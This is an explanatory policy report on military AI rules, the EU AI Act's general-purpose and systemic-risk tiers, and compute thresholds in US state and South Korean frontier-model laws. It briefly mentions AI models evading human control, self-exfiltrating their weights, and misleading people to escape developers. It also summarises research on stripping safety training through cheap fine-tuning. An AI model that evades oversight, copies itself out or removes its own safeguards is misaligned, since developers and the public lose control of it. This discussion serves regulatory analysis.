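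The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute. In June, NSPM-11 made the government's position general policy. Agencies must now end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year.

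The memorandum did not settle what the two limits should mean. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz separate who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do. The ban on remote disabling gives control to the government. Nguyen argues that it remains unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress may decide what the system may lawfully do, and he would give that authority to Congress. That seems right for a rule meant to last, since a supplier's limits bind only its own product and the Pentagon can replace the supplier.

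### The Senate's attempt to spell out human judgment

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Liang lists what the covered systems would have to provide:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene in or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
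- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- compliance with the law of war, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had separately proposed banning AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the bill does not include that ban.

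NOTUS found that the text falls short of detailing what human judgment would look like, while Liang sees an attempt to elaborate the principle. The list supports both descriptions because it specifies what a machine must make possible but sets no minimum for how long an officer must look at a target or what the officer must know. An officer could spend 20 seconds on each target and the system could still meet every item if it kept good records, which would at least let investigators find out afterwards how long the officer had spent.

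Much of the wording came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee also took substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), covers any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" of the department, which would include decision support. But it defines the use of force as "kinetic" force, lethal or not, so a cyberattack on a power grid would not count. Don Beyer's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), also includes AI-enabled systems, but it calls for appropriate levels of "human command responsibility" instead of judgment. Command responsibility differs from judgment because a general can be responsible for an attack that nobody under the general's command considered.

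The committee's text had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote to begin considering the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes. Senators moved again to take it up on 27 July, the last action in the record. The full House passed its own version, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing it with the Senate committee's text. The draft that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave more of the detail to the department.

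On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add limits to the bill. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to act on its planned Autonomous Warfare Command without new legislation. In a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent, the project's leaders wrote that if Congress did not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

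## "General-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" in EU law

The EU AI Act regulates some models before anyone has decided what to use them for. Its chapter on "general-purpose AI models" sets two tiers of duties: basic ones for providers of any such model on the EU market, and stricter ones for providers of models with "systemic risk". Whether a model belongs to either tier hardly depends on its use or the amount of human supervision, although both matter a great deal for AI systems and weapons.

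### How the term entered the Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It assigned duties according to the purpose a provider intended for its system, but a model that can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions has no single purpose. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament later added rules for these models.

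Governments had noticed this problem before chatbots became popular. A Council draft from November 2021 mentioned "general purpose AI systems". The Council's formal position, which ministers adopted a few days after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to them. In June 2023 the Parliament went further. It used the term "foundation model" and wanted every developer of one to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

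In November 2023, a dispute over general-purpose models nearly stopped the Act from passing. France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France feared that binding rules would hold back Mistral, a promising French model developer, and Germany feared the same for Aleph Alpha, its own. The Parliament's negotiators refused to rely on voluntary codes. In the deal of December 2023, the two sides limited the binding safety duties to the most powerful models and let companies use a code of practice to show that they comply.

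### What counts as "general"

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different products. The article gives self-supervised training as an example, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word. Models trained in other ways can also qualify. The definition applies regardless of how a model is released but, like Article 2, excludes models that have not yet reached the market.

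In *General-purpose AI models*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and AI regulator, lists "significant generality" and the range of tasks as separate elements of the definition. It is hard to think of a model that meets only one. Under the Act's preamble, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should count as meeting both. "Significant generality" therefore probably adds nothing to the test.

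The word "competently" excludes a model that attempts many tasks and does most of them badly. "Distinct tasks" is more difficult because there is no agreed way to count tasks. A model that translates between 200 languages performs one task if translation counts as a single task, but 39,800 if each pair of languages counts separately in each direction. The European Commission accepts that the Act gives providers no specific criteria and that a precise list of tasks is not feasible. Its July 2025 guidelines rely instead on its working test of more than 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

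The consultation draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ because the models below that level among its reference examples came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The change also excludes much cheaper projects. By the Commission's method of estimation, 10²³ FLOP takes about 56,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or about $110,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Reaching the draft's threshold would have cost about $11,000, which a small start-up or a determined hobbyist could afford.

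Besides the model that only transcribes speech, the Commission tries the test on other narrow models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the line:

| What the model does | Does it pass the working test? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Plays chess or video games | No, it generates neither language nor pictures | No |
| Models the weather | No, for the same reason | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No, the task is narrow |
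| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No, the task is narrow |
| Composes music from text prompts, with sung lyrics | Yes, because lyrics are speech | No, the task is narrow |
| Makes sound effects and can produce poor speech | Yes | No, the task is narrow |

Two of these verdicts are odd. A model that sharpens images should fail the working test, which requires the ability to make images from text, but the Commission passes it because it produces images of some kind. The model is too narrow to qualify anyway, so this doesn't affect the outcome. The verdict on the music model is a more serious problem. The Commission reasons that a model that draws pictures from text may be general because its flexible output suits many tasks, but it does not explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a model that composes any song a user describes, which it considers narrow.

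Speech models may also become hard to classify, because developers now often build them on top of language models. Such a model might still be able to answer questions or summarise the text it reads aloud. The Commission excludes a speech model only if reading aloud is all it can do competently, so the provider would have to test for abilities it did not intend to offer.

### Systemic risk and the most advanced models

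Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model.

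The Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of ability, so the bar rises as the best models improve. Suppose a company releases a model today that is as capable as the original GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, and took as much compute to train, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would be just as useful to a fraudster as GPT-4 was then, but its maker would have good grounds to argue that it does not belong in the upper tier.

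A reasonable argument for a threshold that rises as the best models improve is that one more model adds little danger if people can already download equally capable ones for free, and defenders have had time to prepare. The argument is weaker for harms that nobody can easily adapt to. For example, a model that could give real help with a chemical weapon would be just as dangerous if it were three years behind the best models.

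Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission explains what this total covers:

- It includes all training that updates the model's parameters, including upgrades after release. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP crosses the line after another 2 × 10²⁴.
- It includes the compute for generating private training data, even discarded data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts all 100.
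- It includes the training of any existing models whose parameters the company merges into the new one.
- It excludes safety tests and failed experiments.
- It excludes the training of a larger "parent" model that teaches a smaller one, a method known as distillation.

A company could train a parent model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then use another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on the parent's answers. Because of the exclusion for distillation, the smaller model would be at half the threshold even if it performed nearly as well as its parent.

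A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts. A notification can therefore arrive months before the model exists.

The provider can use the notification to rebut the presumption, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe. It regards safeguards as part of the risk reduction that the Act requires of upper-tier models, which seems right, because a safeguard is only useful while it stays in place. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

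The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and how many people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. In its advice on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". In an earlier set of answers, it also mentions scaffolding, the software around a model that lets the model plan, use tools and check its own work.

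Officials could therefore designate the distilled model in the example above if they found out how capable it was. They could not designate a narrow model, however dangerous, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

### The duties in each tier

The European Commission sets out which duties apply to which general-purpose AI models. Open-source models have fewer duties than other models unless they are classed as having systemic risk.

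| Duty of the provider | General-purpose model | The same, open-source | With systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
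| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning behind the exemption is that publishing a model already makes it transparent. But a published model reveals little about its training data, so the duties on copyright and the data summary still apply.

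"Open-source" also has a narrower meaning here than in most companies' advertising. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and its parameters, architecture and instructions for use must be public. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or that require large companies to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models would not qualify. A licence may still forbid uses that endanger public safety, and the provider may sell optional support.

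The Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, describes how a company can meet its duties. Its chapter on safety and security is for the upper tier, and every company that signs that chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes an attack or accident easier to cause
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
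- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control and risks to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

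The duty to report incidents also covers loss of control. The European Commission counts the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as a serious incident, which would include a model copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control.

Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, but no legal presumption that it complies. Only official technical standards can provide that presumption, and the European Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. A company that does not sign must explain how it complies by other means and should expect more requests for information.

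### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The AI Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers a company the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

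For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵, it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, equivalent to further training on some 5 trillion tokens. The Commission admits that few modifications are likely to be this large now and describes the rule as forward-looking. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model.

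If the fine-tuner neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For the largest models, this substitute is much lower than the usual threshold. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company that knew that figure could use up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify the model without becoming a provider. A company that could not estimate it would become one at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/46 as much.

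A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has a light burden in the lower tier, because it documents only its own changes and data. In the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

None of this is likely to affect someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to Meta's model with one chip and less than $200. If such a job took 100 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip,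 it would use about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the Commission's method. That is roughly one sixty-thousandth of the amount that would make someone the provider of a modified version of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Newer models may resist tampering better, but the compute needed could rise a thousandfold and still be far below that threshold.

Under the rule's general principle, removing the safeguards from a model that can help with cyberattacks would make someone a provider, because it significantly changes the model's systemic risk, one of the three changes that the Commission named. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in theory apply this principle to someone who stays below it. But it has told developers that fine-tuning makes them providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they exceed a third. It also made an explicit exception for general models below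 the 10²³ line, but none for modifications below the one-third line. A fine-tuner who relied on the guidelines would have a fair complaint if the Commission ignored the one-third figure.

The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer keeps control of the parameters and can screen the customers' examples or refuse the job. The Commission suggests that a modification made this way might count as the developer's own. A developer that publishes its model has to consider the danger of modification before release, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.

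The Digital Omnibus added a ban to the Act that takes a different approach. As the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains, nobody may offer an AI system for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or one that foreseeably makes them because it lacks adequate safeguards. The ban also covers users who bypass safeguards to make such images. Someone who strips the filters from an image model and sells a "nudification" app breaks the ban however little compute the fine-tuning took. The ban works because lawmakers could name the harmful output, which would be harder to do for a model that gives hackers general help.

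### How many models there are, and who checks

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, in a list that ends in mid-2025. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they reached it. Leading developers have released many large models since, so the number must now be higher. More models exceed 10²³ FLOP, probably hundreds at least, because a training run of that size costs about a hundredth as much as one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

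The count of 33 is uncertain because Epoch had high-precision estimates for only nine of the models. For many of the rest, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, so enforcement depends heavily on what companies disclose.

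The rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

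In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including those about compute. They also say that capable AI systems attacked European computer systems in 2026 in incidents involving a loss of control. The AI Office has the power to demand documents and evaluate models itself, so the letter is mainly about expertise and staff.

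Companies have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These would include most of the models on Epoch's list. The Commission applies this extension to a model's whole lifecycle, and it treats anything the company later builds from the same initial training run as the same model. A company could therefore argue that it has until August 2027 to comply for a version released in autumn 2026, if that version came from a training run behind a product already on sale before August 2025.

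The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, finds that it rolled back nothing already in force. It also strengthened the AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, so one authority can examine both a chatbot and the model inside it. The July 2025 guidelines appear to be unchanged, since DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists new guidance from 2026 on high-risk systems and transparency but none on general-purpose models.

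### Does generality track risk?

According to the Act's preamble, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and its systemic risk. This wording implies that the three go together, and they often do. If a hospital, a bank and a school all use products built on one model, a trick that makes the model reveal confidential data may work in all three places. None of the three can repair the model, and only its provider knows how it was trained. Generality also makes it impossible to list a model's uses in advance, which is why the Commission's original approach failed. Some of the dangers in the Code of Practice also seem to require broad ability. For example, a model would probably have to plan, write code and mislead people to escape its developer's control.

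Narrow models can still cause serious harm. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them to skip the state's primary election. The call was an attempt at the kind of manipulation that the Code of Practice covers, but the Commission lists a model that only produces speech from text as an example of a model outside the rules, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Act does require providers to mark synthetic audio, but someone planning a fraud or a fake campaign call has a strong reason to remove the mark. A specialised model for designing biological molecules could be much more dangerous and might also be outside the rules because it is narrow.

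The opposite error, regulating a model that poses little risk, does less harm. The Commission's example model with 600 million parameters exceeds the 10²³ threshold, though it is small enough to run on a phone and unlikely to endanger anyone. Its provider mostly has to write documentation and respect copyright, and has even fewer obligations if the model is open-source.

Generality is therefore a good basis for the lower tier, whose main purpose is to give documentation to the companies that build on a model. A model with many possible uses needs this documentation whether or not it is dangerous. But generality is a poor condition for the upper tier, which is about severe harm. The compute threshold and designation by the Commission can separate the more dangerous general models from the rest, but neither can bring a narrow model into the tier. To close that gap, lawmakers could let the Commission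 designate any model whose capabilities create one of the four risks in the Code of Practice. This would require amending Article 51 and would leave developers of scientific models somewhat unsure whether the Commission might designate theirs.

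## "Frontier model": drawing the line by training compute

US rules on the most capable AI models depend on training compute even more than the EU AI Act does, and the main ones share a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, when the largest known training run, GPT-4's, was about a fifth of that size. Lawmakers in California, New York and South Korea then adopted it. By late 2026, developers were training some of the best models with less compute than the threshold.

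### The same number in five texts

Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts build biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. A company can't check an untrained model against that description, so the order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

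The interim conditions also set a much lower line of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. ESM3, a protein model which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological line but only a hundredth of the general one. The later texts all dropped the biological line, so they don't cover specialised models like ESM3.

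| Text | Compute line | Added tests | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ for mainly biological data | None in the interim conditions | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
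| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶, including later training | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Safety framework, reports on models and incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (2024) and its decree | At least 10²⁶ in total | Among the most advanced, with serious effects on people's safety or rights | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |

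SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, combined the compute line with a $100 million cost test. At the rent assumed earlier, $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $110 million, so the two tests nearly coincided. They would soon have diverged as chips became cheaper. At $1 an hour, a run would need about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to cost $100 million, so the bill would have covered fewer models. The line should instead fall over time as training methods improve.

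The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figures by regulation, but under the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the original figures would have stayed in force if the agency missed that date. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

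A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The two bills differ mainly in the duties they impose. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, it would also have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors. SB 53 binds only developers, and mostly requires them to publish and report information.

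### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. The operations counted include those used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at a task.) A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

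Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

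These duties concern only "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk of a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If criminals used a frontier model for a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

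The legislators knew that their compute threshold might miss some risks. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend a new threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change it.

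### New York, Illinois and South Korea

Under the RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, a model counted as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost over $100 million. A smaller model distilled from such a model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

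Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced the cost tests for developers with the $500 million revenue test. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the New York law and a newer one in Illinois as inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

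South Korea's AI Basic Act left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10²⁶. To be covered, a system must also be among the most advanced and have a broad, serious effect on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. These extra tests only narrow the class, so a dangerous system below 10²⁶ is still not covered, and a system above it can be excluded for being slightly out of date. The Korean threshold is the easiest of the five to correct because the government can change the decree without asking parliament to amend the act. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

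### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare noted in October that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily check which models it covers.

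A threshold matters less in a voluntary scheme, because a company can decline to take part whatever the size of its model. The federal government's leverage over an unwilling company comes mainly from other powers, especially export controls.

### Frontier Claude models below 10²⁶

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. Some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. Until the paper was published in December 2026, it was reasonable to assume that training a frontier model had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released in early 2025, was more than four times that number.

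Kaplan says this is because better algorithms have recently contributed more to capability than larger training runs have. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, also reports his forecast that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute would still be scarce and valuable, because the developer would need large amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

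According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, clarified that the figure includes RL and other training after the first stage. If it had left out RL, some of these models might still have crossed the line under SB 53's broader total. It is less clear how Anthropic counts a model that continues the training of an earlier one. SB 53 adds both rounds of training together, so such a model could cross the line even if neither round does so alone.

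A Claude model that stays below 10²⁶ operations, as SB 53 counts them, is not subject to the model-based duties in California, New York and South Korea. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the same model might still be in the Act's upper tier. In California, Anthropic would not have to publish a report on the model before releasing it or include it in the safety framework. If people lost control of the model and someone was injured, Anthropic would not have to report the incident, because California's law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

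Anthropic probably remains a "large frontier developer", because "most" implies that some of its models exceeded 10²⁶. One such model is enough to subject a company with Anthropic's revenue to the heavier duties, though only for its models above 10²⁶. A rival that followed Kaplan's forecast and never crossed 10²⁶ would not be a frontier developer, so SB 53 would not require anything of it, even if it had the most capable model in the world and more revenue than Anthropic.

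### How quickly the line goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the amount it takes after t years is

compute needed = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

It falls to 10²⁵ when 6ᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), found slower progress, with the compute needed halving about every eight months. The table compares the two rates and gives the cost at the faster rate, assuming the same $2 an hour throughout.

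| Time from now | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | Operations needed, halving every eight months | Cost at the sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | $110 million |
| 15 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | $12 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $3 million |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $500,000 |

Even at the slower rate, the compute needed for the capability falls well below the threshold in the time a legislature might need to amend a statute. But a small company may not get the full gain. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The $500,000 figure is therefore probably too low for a newcomer that only does small training runs.

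The rate may also have changed in 2026. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that the sixfold gain has become seven times larger, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, larger models may account for part of the fall, and scores on a broad index of capabilities have not accelerated as much.

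When Biden signed his order, the more common worry was that the line would soon cover too many models. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing four- or fivefold a year, which would have taken ordinary commercial models past 10²⁶ within a few years. Some models have since crossed the line as compute grew, but Anthropic's figures show that a developer can now reach the frontier without that much compute.

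How a legislature should handle drift depends on the danger it has in mind. If it wants to catch every model that could help to build a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold as fast as methods improve. If it wants to follow the few most advanced models, it needs to know the range of compute used in current frontier training runs, which outsiders evidently did not know. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates such figures, wrote in reply to backslashN that he had put the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Kaplan's post, he used a figure about four times lower.

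### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Under SB 53, as in the EU, the compute used to train a distilled model's larger parent model probably doesn't count toward the distilled model's total. The law adds up the stages of training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which fits further training of the same network but not a new network trained from scratch on the parent model's answers. New York's original bill explicitly covered distilled models through its $5 million branch, but only if the parent model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, so a model distilled from one of the smaller Claude models would not have been covered.

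Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without a larger first stage of training. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's comparison of several models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

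The first three models have nearly the same loss but very different scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out, had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. Kaplan used these figures to argue against OpenAI's proposal that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. They are weaker evidence against SB 53, which includes RL in its total, but they do show that developers can get very different results depending on how they use compute.

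RL compute is also harder to count, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer then trains on half of those tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, that adds 3 × 10²⁴. The natural reading of SB 53 includes both, although a developer might argue that the attempts it discarded never trained the model.

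Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining, the first stage of training. Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, improvements after pretraining account for around half of recent progress.

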